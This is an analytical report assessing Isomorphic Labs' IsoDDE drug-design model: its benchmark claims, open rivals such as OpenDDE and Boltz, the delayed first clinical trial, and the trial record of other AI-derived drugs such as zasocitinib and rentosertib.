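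This result is impressive, but many published structures already showed the thalidomide pocket, so only the second pocket tested IsoDDE's ability to find something new. It is also one case, which Isomorphic chose after the discovery. A chemist who did not know the answer would have received a list of possible pockets and had to decide which were real.

### What outsiders cannot check

Isomorphic ran all these comparisons itself. Outsiders cannot repeat them because the company has released neither the model nor an online service for submitting test cases. Morehead, in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, finds the results compelling but notes that third parties currently cannot verify them.

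A developer can honestly report higher scores than other people get, because it knows the best settings for its model. Hua and colleagues reported that OpenDDE predicted 70.0 percent of FoldBench's antibody cases acceptably, but when Jang and colleagues ran the released model, they got 59.4 percent. Different inputs or numbers of attempts may explain the gap. Because OpenDDE is open, anyone can investigate, which isn't possible with IsoDDE. If IsoDDE's scores fell by as much when others ran it, it would still beat AlphaFold 3 on most of the tests, but by less.

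Scientists in the field were still impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, told Nature that the software was a major advance, "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most struck by its accuracy on molecules very different from those in the training data, and thought the company must have done something new to achieve it. According to the article, which Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the 27-page technical report gives little idea of how to achieve similar results.

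Another possibility is that Isomorphic had better data. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures and affinity measurements. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that the report followed Isomorphic's extensive efforts to form partnerships and perhaps gain access to such data, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed. This matters for interpreting the 50 percent on Runs N' Poses, because a case that looks unfamiliar beside the public archive may closely resemble a private structure in the training data. IsoDDE would then have had an easier task than AlphaFold 3.

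Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, replied that the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the results come from combining computing, data and algorithms. He said the company had no plans to reveal the method. He also said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for partners, use different data sources from the version in the report. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, listed public data, synthetic data (computer-generated examples) and data that the company tries to license. It is unclear from their answers how much licensed data, if any, went into the version that produced the scores.

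Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads the non-profit company Boltz, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still making large gains with public data. He has an interest in this being true, but he also knows more than most people about what public data can do.

Isomorphic has since posted a second version of the report, which *OriDynamics* (2026) cites. The training data was still a problem for outsiders in November, when Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison. They wrote that the report gives the data's cutoff date but not its contents, so a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in data. Valence Labs (2026) made a similar complaint about TerraBind, another closed affinity model, and Walters noted that the drug-design company Genesis Molecular AI had not disclosed the source of the synthetic data behind its model Pearl.

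### Whether the lead has lasted

If Corso is right, rivals should be able to catch up using public data, and on antibodies they have come close. Hua and colleagues released OpenDDE in July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's report, and said it reached IsoDDE's level of accuracy. They trained it on public structures from before October 2021 and on computer-generated ones, using about 414,000 GPU hours. Several groups have reported results on FoldBench, which allows a rough comparison. Jang and colleagues' SoupFold, in the last two rows, averages the internal tables of four co-folding models before generating a structure.

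| Program | Who ran the test | Antibody and target | Protein and small molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Isomorphic | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenDDE | Hua and colleagues | 70.0% | – |
| OpenDDE | Jang and colleagues | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| ESMFold2 | Jang and colleagues | 52.4% | 64.3% |
| OpenDDE with SoupFold | Jang and colleagues | 68.2% | 63.7% |
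| ESMFold2 with SoupFold | Jang and colleagues | 62.9% | 67.7% |

"IsoDDE-level" is somewhat generous to OpenDDE even on its developers' own figures, and they mention a remaining gap elsewhere in the same paper. But OpenDDE's 70 percent is much closer to IsoDDE's 75.6 than any open model was in February, which gives Corso's view some support, at least for antibodies.

Most of Isomorphic's partnership work focuses on small molecules, but Hua and colleagues say they did not optimise OpenDDE for them. In the hardest group of Runs N' Poses, Jang and colleagues got 15.6 percent from OpenDDE, 21.1 percent from Protenix (an open model from ByteDance), 27.8 percent from ESMFold2 and 28.9 percent from AlphaFold 3. Combining the models did not raise the best score above 28.9 percent. As of September 2026, none of these open programs was near the 50 percent that Isomorphic had reported in February.

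Commercial rivals are harder to compare with IsoDDE. In *Pearl* (2025), published more than three months before IsoDDE appeared, Genesis reported that its model Pearl beat AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses. In 2026 it released a faster version, which beats AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and two other models by 3 to 15 percentage points on the benchmark's newer cases, according to *DeCAF-Pearl*. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), which describes the method, used 702 structures from after 1 June 2023. These include easy cases as well as hard ones, and the DeCAF-Pearl figures count the best of five attempts, so those figures cannot be compared with IsoDDE's 50 percent.

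Genesis Molecular AI (2026) also tested Pearl on 802 compounds that bind to a single viral protein. It reported that the best of 25 attempts met a stricter limit of 1 ångström for 70 percent of the compounds with Pearl and 27 percent with Protenix, the best of the other individual models. Genesis had given Pearl the pocket's location, which makes the task easier. Like Isomorphic's results, these come from a company testing its own product. The comparison did not include IsoDDE.

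The data for that test came from OpenBind, a project that publishes new structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Colbert (2026) reported in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that the project released 717 of these structures in August 2026, together with an open co-folding model. New structures make good test cases because no earlier public archive contained them. Isomorphic could answer some of its critics by letting an outside group run IsoDDE on such a set before the set is published.

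In November, Pandit and colleagues still listed IsoDDE as having the highest reported affinity scores on several benchmarks. It has therefore kept its published lead on small molecules for nine months, but it lost most of its lead on antibodies after about five. Isomorphic has presumably improved the software since February, so its actual lead may be larger than the published one. Still, OpenDDE's rapid progress suggests that investors should not count on better predictions alone to keep competitors away for many years.

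### What the Biohub data may add

Isomorphic is also helping to pay for a new source of data. On 7 October 2026, Biohub, a non-profit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced a $1.8 billion project with the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, reports that Isomorphic, Google DeepMind and Meta are contributing $300 million between them, but does not give Isomorphic's share.

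The purpose is to measure how cells respond to change, in many more cell types than researchers have studied so far, and to train AI models on the results. For example, a laboratory might switch off one gene at a time in liver cells and record which other genes become more or less active. This kind of data is relevant to choosing a target, the step in drug development where IsoDDE's published abilities help least, and has little to do with how a molecule fits into a pocket. A model that could predict what happens in a diseased cell when a drug blocks a particular protein might save Isomorphic from designing an excellent molecule for the wrong target.

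Isomorphic is unlikely to benefit soon. The Department of Energy will spread its contribution of more than $500 million over five years, and Biohub is putting $400 million into better measuring tools that must be invented before anyone can use them at scale. The NIH is contributing existing datasets that cost more than $500 million to build, so over a quarter of the announced total is not new money. Cells in a dish also behave differently from cells in a patient, and a model trained on cells in a dish will reflect that difference.

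Commercial funders get each data release a year before everyone else. Isomorphic will presumably share that head start with Meta and Google DeepMind, and any competitor can use the data afterwards. The early access may be useful to Isomorphic, but the company will not own the data the way a drug company owns its private archive.

### What a known answer leaves out

Every case in a structure benchmark contains a molecule that binds, because laboratories rarely produce a structure of a molecule that doesn't. Chemists looking for a new drug face the opposite situation, in which almost nothing binds. Suppose that a collection of a million compounds contains 100 that bind to a target, and that a program recognises 90 of them while wrongly accepting 1 percent of the rest. It would select about 10,000 compounds that do not bind along with the 90 that do, and fewer than one in a hundred of its choices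 would be any good. (The numbers are invented, but the proportions are not unusual.)

Researchers have found this weakness in other co-folding models. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on 557 structures of molecules bound to a viral protein, none of which were in the models' training data. The models often placed the molecule correctly, sometimes even when they got the protein's shape wrong. They were worse at telling real binders from false ones in searches of large collections. IsoDDE may do better, but its results on known structures don't show that it does.

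The February tests also cover only part of what IsoDDE is for, and Isomorphic called them a preview of "a subset" of its abilities. They measure predictions about molecules that others had already designed, but the company's stated aim is to generate new ones. A program could make accurate predictions about known molecules and still propose new ones that are impossible to make or work no better than a chemist's own ideas. For this reason, Morehead calls laboratory validation the ultimate test. Some rivals have begun to publish such results. In June, Boltz reported molecules that bound to 6 of 10 difficult targets, according to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API*.

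None of the four tests measured the other properties a drug needs, such as solubility and safety. Isomorphic may well have models for some of them, but it did not report their accuracy in February. It also did not compare a project that used IsoDDE with a similar one that did not, to see whether chemists needed fewer compounds or less time.

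## Laboratory results and the delayed first trial

Benchmarks use molecules that have already been made and measured, whereas chemists have to make a newly designed molecule before they can test the software's prediction. Isomorphic says its designs have done well in these laboratory tests, both in its own programmes and in those with partners, but it has published hardly any of the measurements.

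### How a laboratory tests a new design

Making a small molecule usually takes a chemist several weeks and a series of reactions, and some designs that look excellent on a screen cannot be made. Scientists then measure how tightly the compound binds to its target protein. In one common method, they fix the protein to a sensor, wash the compound over it, and record how fast the compound attaches and falls off. From this they calculate the concentration at which half the protein molecules have the compound attached. A first hit might reach that point at 10 micromolar (millionths of a mole per litre). A good drug often reaches it at 10 nanomolar or less, which means it binds at least a thousand times more tightly.

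A compound can bind without doing anything useful, so scientists also expose the target, or living cells, to rising doses and plot the effect as a concentration-response curve. To check selectivity, they repeat the measurement on similar proteins. For example, humans have more than 500 kinases with broadly similar pockets, so a company designing a drug against one will normally test it on a few hundred others. Early toxicity tests use liver cells and a heart protein called hERG, because drugs that block hERG can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

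Compounds that pass these tests are then given to animals, usually mice or rats. Researchers measure how much of the compound reaches the blood and how long it stays there, then test whether it works, for instance by comparing tumour growth in treated and untreated mice. The formal safety studies in two species come later.

Developers often sum up the early part of this work as a hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind. A hit rate means little without the number of designs tested, the strength of binding that counted as a hit, and controls. Some compounds stick to almost any protein, so a careful laboratory runs the same test on an unrelated protein, and includes a known binder to check that the test works. The most informative control would be to give the same target and budget to a team of chemists without the software, but that is expensive and companies rarely do it.

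### What Isomorphic has said about its results

Isomorphic's claims have grown more confident during 2026. In the May funding announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2026), Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg said the engine had identified "viable candidates with unprecedented speed". In the November release, the company reported positive preclinical results in cancer, in immune disease and in its work with partners. Jaderberg also said its teams were "routinely solving" biological problems that had held up conventional research for decades, but the company did not name any of them.

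Jaderberg gave more detail in an article in September, five years after the company's founding. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese account of the article, its main example is a protein identified only as "Target D". A drug designer specified the target, the molecule's intended effect on it, and the required selectivity, solubility and ability to cross cell membranes. AI agents then spent two to four days generating and refining molecules, first trying many different chemical frameworks and then concentrating on the most promising. They were looking for designs on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse.

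Isomorphic compared the resulting molecules with reference molecules from the scientific literature, which human experts had taken three to five years to develop. 新智元 reports that the AI-designed molecules performed extremely well, citing concentration-response curves, and that they were ideal starting points for further development. If that is right, the software did in days work that normally takes years, and laboratory tests confirmed the result. This is the best evidence Isomorphic has offered that IsoDDE can design molecules, in addition to predicting how existing ones bind.

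The result is still hard to assess. Without the target's name, other chemists cannot judge whether it was difficult or whether the reference molecules were the best available. Drug companies often keep their best compounds unpublished for years. If the reference molecules were in IsoDDE's training data, the software also started with those three to five years of human work. The two to four days cover only the computing, not the time spent making and testing compounds. One successful target, chosen by the company, also does not establish a success rate. Isomorphic may have tried other targets, with better or worse results.

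Jaderberg also claimed that the company had found new biological mechanisms and designed molecules that open previously unknown pockets. Laboratory experiments, he said, had confirmed how those molecules work. Such discoveries would be more valuable than speed, because a new pocket might let Isomorphic make drugs that competitors cannot. Published data are also most needed for this claim, since a single structure showing the molecule in its pocket would be strong evidence for it.

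Jaderberg's boldest statement is "Our hypothesis has been proven." Dina quoted it on 5 November, directly after describing the September article, so it probably comes from there. If the hypothesis was that AI can design molecules that work in laboratory tests, Isomorphic's own data could well have proven it. But investors at a $50 billion valuation need the company to produce better medicines, or more of them, and preclinical data can't prove that it will. Jaderberg seems to know this. At a Bloomberg conference in London on 2 November, he said the company's drug work was still preclinical and that Isomorphic was in its "first innings".

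Hassabis's figure of more than 20 programmes is also hard to interpret. A programme can be a target that chemists started on last month or a molecule about to enter trials, and Isomorphic has not said how many are at each stage or how many belong to partners. In May, BioSpace noted that the company had not disclosed any molecule in its pipeline. Six months later, MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the $5 billion announcement included no underlying data and did not identify the first candidate for trials.

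A patent application for a new compound has to disclose its structure, so patents sometimes reveal what a drug company would rather keep private. IPQwery's register for August 2026 lists 21 patent entries under Isomorphic's name. The most common categories are all computational, and 12 of the entries are classed under predicting how molecules dock or bind. One application, *Automated Ligand Design*, names Jaderberg as an inventor and closely matches his account of Target D. In the application, a controller sets criteria for a molecule and a generative model proposes candidates that meet them. The program then scores the candidates and uses the scores to update the controller before the next round.

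The lack of an obvious drug patent is only weak evidence that Isomorphic has no good drugs. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so a compound that Isomorphic first tried to patent after February 2025 may not have appeared by August 2026. Drug companies also prefer to file late, because a patent usually lasts 20 years from filing and preclinical work uses up part of that time before the drug can be sold. Partners may own the patents on molecules from their projects with Isomorphic.

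Isomorphic therefore has ordinary commercial reasons for saying little. Its new investors may have seen much more under confidentiality agreements, as is usual before a large private investment. Outsiders have favourable statements from people who were raising money, and one anonymous example.

### What comparable models have done in the laboratory

Some of Isomorphic's rivals have published more, mostly on proteins rather than small molecules. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Chai Discovery, an American company backed by OpenAI, described laboratory tests of its model Chai-2. The model designed antibodies, or smaller antibody fragments called nanobodies, against 52 targets, and the company's scientists made no more than 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs bound to their targets, and half the targets had at least one binder after a single round of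 testing.

Chai-2's successes must have been concentrated on some targets. If every design had had an independent 16 percent chance of binding, 20 attempts would have produced at least one binder for about 97 percent of targets, but Chai-2 found binders for 50 percent. A company interested in a particular target therefore can't assume that the average hit rate applies to that target.

Chai chose targets for which the Protein Data Bank had no structure with an antibody or nanobody attached, so the model could not copy a known answer. Chai reported a hit rate more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods. That is a large advance for the software, but it is not a comparison with a conventional antibody search on the same 52 targets. A conventional search may find binders for most of them, but only by screening enormous numbers of antibodies, so the practical gain from Chai's model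 is that researchers have to make only 20 for each target.

The Boltz team ran a stricter test of unfamiliar cases in *BoltzGen* (Stark, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), choosing nine targets with little resemblance to any protein whose structure had been solved with a partner attached. They tested 15 or fewer designs per target and found nanomolar binders for six of the nine. Nine targets are too few to give a precise success rate, but the result makes it unlikely that these models succeed only by recalling their training data.

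These results make Isomorphic's claims more believable. R&D World places Boltz-2 and Chai-1, earlier models from the same two groups, roughly level with AlphaFold 3 and a generation behind IsoDDE. If teams with weaker structure prediction can design proteins that bind, Isomorphic probably can too. But the results also make its achievement less unusual, which is a drawback for anyone investing at a $50 billion valuation. Gabriele Corso of Boltz told Callaway (2026) that IsoDDE's scores were a baseline for others to match and then pass.

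These hit rates do not carry over to Isomorphic's main work on small molecules. Hit rates depend heavily on the type of molecule. In Chai-2's results, 68 percent of miniproteins (small, simple designed proteins) bound, compared with 16 percent of antibodies and nanobodies. Cells can make almost any designed protein from a DNA sequence, but every small molecule needs its own chemical recipe. A small molecule also has far less surface to grip its target. Boltz's result from June, in which its small molecules bound to 6 of 10 difficult targets, is a closer comparison. But binding is only the start of the chemists' work, and Isomorphic says its lead programmes are well beyond that point.

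### The first trial keeps moving

Hassabis set the original date at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year and that this was the plan (Bloomberg, *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*). In July, Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, said the next big milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings", and that the company was hiring for it and getting very close (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*).

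No trial had begun by the end of 2025. Back in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported this as a delay. In the spring, Jaderberg told a London audience that human studies were coming soon but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead, a small business news site. By 17 November, Hassabis would no longer commit to 2026 and said only that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more news in 2027.

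Quartz (2026) reported in May that Hassabis had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" when he gave the 2025 deadline and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had since begun. He declined to name the drug or the disease. His explanation isn't very convincing, because he had said "clinical trials" and called them the plan, and six months later Murdoch was talking about testing in humans. It seems more likely that the company expected to start clinical trials around the end of 2025, or not long after, and was wrong.

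The first trial now looks much more likely to begin in 2027 than in 2026. A chief executive who expected to dose a patient within six weeks would have had little reason to withhold the date while announcing a $5 billion round. A 2026 start is still possible, but in the United States Isomorphic would have had to file by about the start of December to allow for the 30-day review. "On track" could mean that it has filed or that it is still preparing the documents.

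A slip of a year or more can have innocent explanations. Animal safety studies and manufacturing work commonly take 12 to 18 months after a company chooses a candidate, and better design software does little to shorten them. A company run by machine-learning researchers could easily underestimate that stage. Isomorphic may also have found a better molecule and restarted the formal studies with it, which would be sensible if the improvement was large. It raised $2.1 billion in May, so it had no need to rush a mediocre drug into human trials to impress investors. Getting close to a first trial five years after founding is also not slow by industry standards, especially since the company had to build much of its software in that time.

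The worrying explanation for the delay is that a lead molecule failed. It might have harmed animals at doses close to the effective one, disappeared from the blood too quickly, or worked in cells but not in mice. Such failures are common in drug development, but they would matter more at Isomorphic because its software is supposed to make them rarer. None of the benchmarks the company published in February measured toxicity. A failure of this kind would suggest that IsoDDE is good at finding molecules that bind but not yet at finding safe ones, and competitors are also learning to find molecules that bind.

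No public information shows which explanation is right, and both could be true of different programmes. The innocent explanation seems more likely to account for most of the delay, because the preparatory studies take so long that 2025 was probably an unrealistic date when Hassabis gave it. Even so, the delay is a reason to trust the company's forecasts less. In January 2025, Hassabis also spoke of cutting drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". Judging by Target D, Isomorphic may have done that for one part of the process, but getting a drug to its first patient has so far taken about as long as it does at other companies.

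Murdoch told Nolan that Isomorphic eventually aimed to license out its own drugs after early-stage trials, so each year's delay to the first trial also pushes back the point at which it could license one. Once a trial begins, the company will find it harder to keep the drug anonymous, because public trial registries normally list the drug's name or code name, the disease and the number of patients. Outsiders will then be able to follow at least one of the 20 programmes.

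## Clinical trials of drugs that other companies designed with AI

Isomorphic will probably not test a drug in people before 2027, so the only human trial results so far come from other companies. Dozens of their drugs have completed phase 1, but few have completed phase 2. The companies use the label "AI drug" whether machine learning designed the molecule or only suggested a target or a new disease for an old compound.

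### The usual success rates

According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase 1, about 33 percent from phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from phase 3. At those rates, if 100 drugs enter trials, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and 6 or 7 get through it. Of the 100, 47 drop out in phase 2, more than in either of the other phases.

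Other estimates differ, partly because they cover different years and kinds of drug. Isomorphic's 2022 figure of 12 percent for FDA approval is about twice what these rates imply, and would require about half the drugs in phase 3 to succeed. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, citing a report by the data company PitchBook, gives industry averages of 40 to 65 percent for phase 1 and 29 percent for phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the phase 2 average at about 40 percent. The same review puts a cancer drug's chance of passing all three phases at less than 5 percent. Cancer is one of the two areas Isomorphic has chosen for its own drugs.

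### Counts of AI-designed drugs

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of how AI drugs fare in trials. They went through the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, those built around AI from the start, and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. About half the studies were in cancer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the results by phase. The intervals in the table are simple binomial calculations from those results and show the range of true success rates that fit them reasonably well.

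| Phase | Drugs with results | Successes | Success rate | 95 percent interval | Industry averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 70% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

The phase 1 result looks like a real advantage, though its size depends on the comparison. If AI drugs had the 70 percent success rate that the FDA gives for drugs in general, a group of 24 would do this well only about 4 percent of the time. If their success rate were instead the 40 percent average, luck could not explain the result. But the interval for the AI drugs' success rate starts at 68 percent, so the true rate could be only slightly above the top of the industry range.

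A high success rate in phase 1 also may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes have worked on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A conventional company that chose the same easy projects might have done just as well. To tell whether AI or the choice of projects explains the success rate, researchers would have to compare each AI drug with conventional drugs that act on the same target.

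Jayatunga and colleagues also counted existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and compounds against targets that AI had found, even if AI did not design the molecule. So an unknown share of the 75 are not AI-designed molecules, the kind that matters for judging Isomorphic. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the outcome data comes from the companies themselves. Companies tend to announce good results promptly and bad ones quietly, if at all, which would raise the reported success rates.

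These drugs had all entered trials by 2023, and chemists usually design a molecule years before it enters trials, so few of them can owe much to AlphaFold 2 and none to AlphaFold 3. A good phase 1 success rate or a disappointing phase 2 rate for molecules from 2018 is therefore limited evidence for or against IsoDDE, which dates from 2026.

Later publications mostly repeat the first count. PitchBook's figures for AI drugs, a 40 percent success rate in phase 2 from ten trials, look like the same data, although BioSpace presents them as confirmation that the excitement was justified. PitchBook calls 40 percent an improvement because it uses an industry average of 29 percent for comparison. Reviews that use an average of about 40 percent conclude from the same ten trials that AI has made no difference. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites a 2025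 paper in Nature Biotechnology for the advantage in phase 1 and warns that this advantage might not hold up in further testing.

Researchers presented a larger count at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that it covered 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies, all of which had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed a later stage. The 2024 count included ten phase 2 results, so the two teams must have defined AI drugs or completion differently. The new count shows that far more AI drugs are now in trials, but it doesn't improve the estimate of how many work, since a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it.

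### How little ten trials can establish

The 40 percent success rate, or four drugs out of ten, is weak evidence that AI improved results in phase 2. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 29 percent chance of success, there would still be a 32 percent chance of four or more successes. The binomial probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes are 3.3, 13.3, 24.4 and 26.6 percent, and the 32 percent is what remains.

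If AI had doubled the success rate to 58 percent, which would transform the drug industry, the same formula gives a 20 percent chance of four or fewer successes in ten trials. Ten trials are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a doubled success rate from no improvement.

Reclassifying a single trial would also remove most of the difference from the industry average. If a stricter judge counted one of the four successes as a failure, the rate would fall to 30 percent, and PitchBook's industry average is 29 percent. Researchers would need about 140 completed phase 2 trials to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40 percent from that average. At the current pace, that will take many years. For now, individual drugs are more informative than the totals, provided it is clear what AI did for each.

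### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a once-daily pill for psoriasis. In psoriasis, the immune system causes red, scaly patches on the skin. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes signals inside immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese drug company Takeda is developing it.

Takeda's two large phase 3 trials leave no serious doubt that zasocitinib works against plaque psoriasis. Doctors randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older pill, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking which (Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data*, 2026). After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 percent of the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on the placebo. In one of the trials, which had 1,108 participants, about 30 percent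 of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin by week 16 (RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 study of oral zasocitinib in plaque psoriasis*).

There is a possible safety concern with zasocitinib. AJMC (2026) reports serious adverse events in 3 percent of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5 percent on apremilast and under 1 percent on placebo. Patients in such trials often switch from placebo to the drug after a few months, so Takeda may have observed people on zasocitinib for longer, which would explain some of the difference. Takeda says it found no new safety signals.

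Takeda then compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2, and has been on sale since 2022. Takeda enrolled 606 people in eight countries. At week 16, 35 percent of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent of those on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The comparison is especially useful for judging software like IsoDDE because the drugs share a target, so the choice of target cannot explain the gap, and most of it must come from the molecule and its dose. Takeda emphasises that zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the related JAK enzymes. A more selective drug can often be safe at doses that block its target more completely, though the trial did not test whether this explains the result.

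Zasocitinib is weaker evidence for AI than for careful molecular design. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus screened over 13,000 compounds by computer, using machine learning alongside physics-based simulations. This approach differs from AlphaFold 3's. Peter Tummino, who heads research and development at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020. He had commercial reasons to accept the title, which makes his reluctance more credible.

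### Rentosertib, a new target and a new molecule

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib fits the label much better. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue and identified an enzyme called TNIK as a target. Other models then generated candidate molecules and improved them by trial and error on the computer. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico took about 30 months from identifying the target to starting phase 1, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, while conventional projects often take three to six years.

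The phase 2a results appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2025. Insilico tested the drug on 71 patients at 21 sites in China (*Redefining drug discovery*). They were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, so only about 18 people took the highest daily dose as a single dose. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety. Doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It normally falls as the disease advances, and existing drugs only slow the fall. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group.

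An actual improvement would be remarkable in this disease, but the uncertainty is large. IntuitionLabs gives a 95 percent interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the top-dose group alone, but the drug's effect is measured by the difference from placebo, which was 118.7 millilitres. If the placebo results were about as variable as those on the top dose, the interval for that difference runs from roughly −5 to +242 millilitres. This just includes zero, so chance is a possible explanation, though not the most likely one. Improvement also increased with the dose, which is more likely if the drug works than if the result was due to chance.

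In September 2026, Insilico began a phase 3 trial that should settle whether rentosertib works. It plans to give about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. If rentosertib succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that AI can find both a target that matters in patients and a molecule to act on it. IsoDDE's published abilities cover only finding the molecule.

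A third drug, GB-0895, is also in phase 3. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise this antibody to bind very tightly to TSLP, a protein involved in asthma, and to last long enough for one injection every six months. Companies already sell an antibody against TSLP, so, as with zasocitinib, AI may have improved the molecule but the target was known. Each of the drug's two trials is due to include 786 people with severe asthma, and the main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

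### Drugs that failed

Recursion Pharmaceuticals, an American company, has one of the longest records in the field. Its scientists photograph huge numbers of cells under the microscope and use machine learning to spot compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. An early version of this method identified REC-994, an existing compound. Recursion tested it in 62 people with cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease that causes clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Early brain scans suggested a benefit at the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with others for a nerve-tumour disease and a bowel infection. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the company's restructuring partly to REC-994's limited efficacy. The drug's failure is better evidence of the risk in drawing conclusions from cells in a dish than of the quality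 of design software, because AI did not design the molecule.

Verge Genomics used AI to choose the target for its drug VRG50635. Its software searched data from patients' tissue for the causes of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and selected an enzyme called PIKfyve. The drug did not get beyond an early-stage trial, and Bilodeau counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks. Almost every ALS drug fails, however its target was chosen, so this failure is only mild evidence against Verge's approach. With rentosertib included, AI-selected targets have produced one promising result and one bad one, about what an optimist would expect from targets chosen through conventional biology.

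Other drugs failed earlier or for different reasons. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Exscientia designed with the Japanese company Sumitomo, went no further than phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 failed in phase 2a. IntuitionLabs also lists SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug from Schrödinger, the company whose simulation software Nimbus used to find zasocitinib. Schrödinger stopped the phase 1 trial in 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to two patients' deaths. Much the same methods therefore produced zasocitinib, one of the field's best drugs, and SGR-2921, one of its most dangerous, and a high average success rate in phase 1 does not guarantee that any particular molecule will succeed.

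### Whether a regulator has approved an AI-designed drug

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, whose editors rechecked their list on 18 November. The candidates with the best claims are probably years apart. The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review, which is faster than the standard one, and should decide in mid-March 2027. European regulators are also reviewing it. Rentosertib's investigator estimates that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3, so it could come in 2029 or 2030 if all goes well.

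There is no official list of AI-discovered drugs, because the FDA's approval records do not classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them. Which drug counts as the first to be approved therefore depends on the definition. The broadest definition includes old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, which Jayatunga and colleagues also counted. Baricitinib, an arthritis pill, already meets it. BenevolentAI's software identified the drug as a possible treatment for COVID-19 in early 2020, and the FDA approved it for hospitalised patients in 2022. Under a middle definition, zasocitinib will probably be the first. Zasocitinib does not meet the strictest definition, which requires machine learning to have generated the molecule, so the first under that definition would have to be rentosertib or a similar drug.

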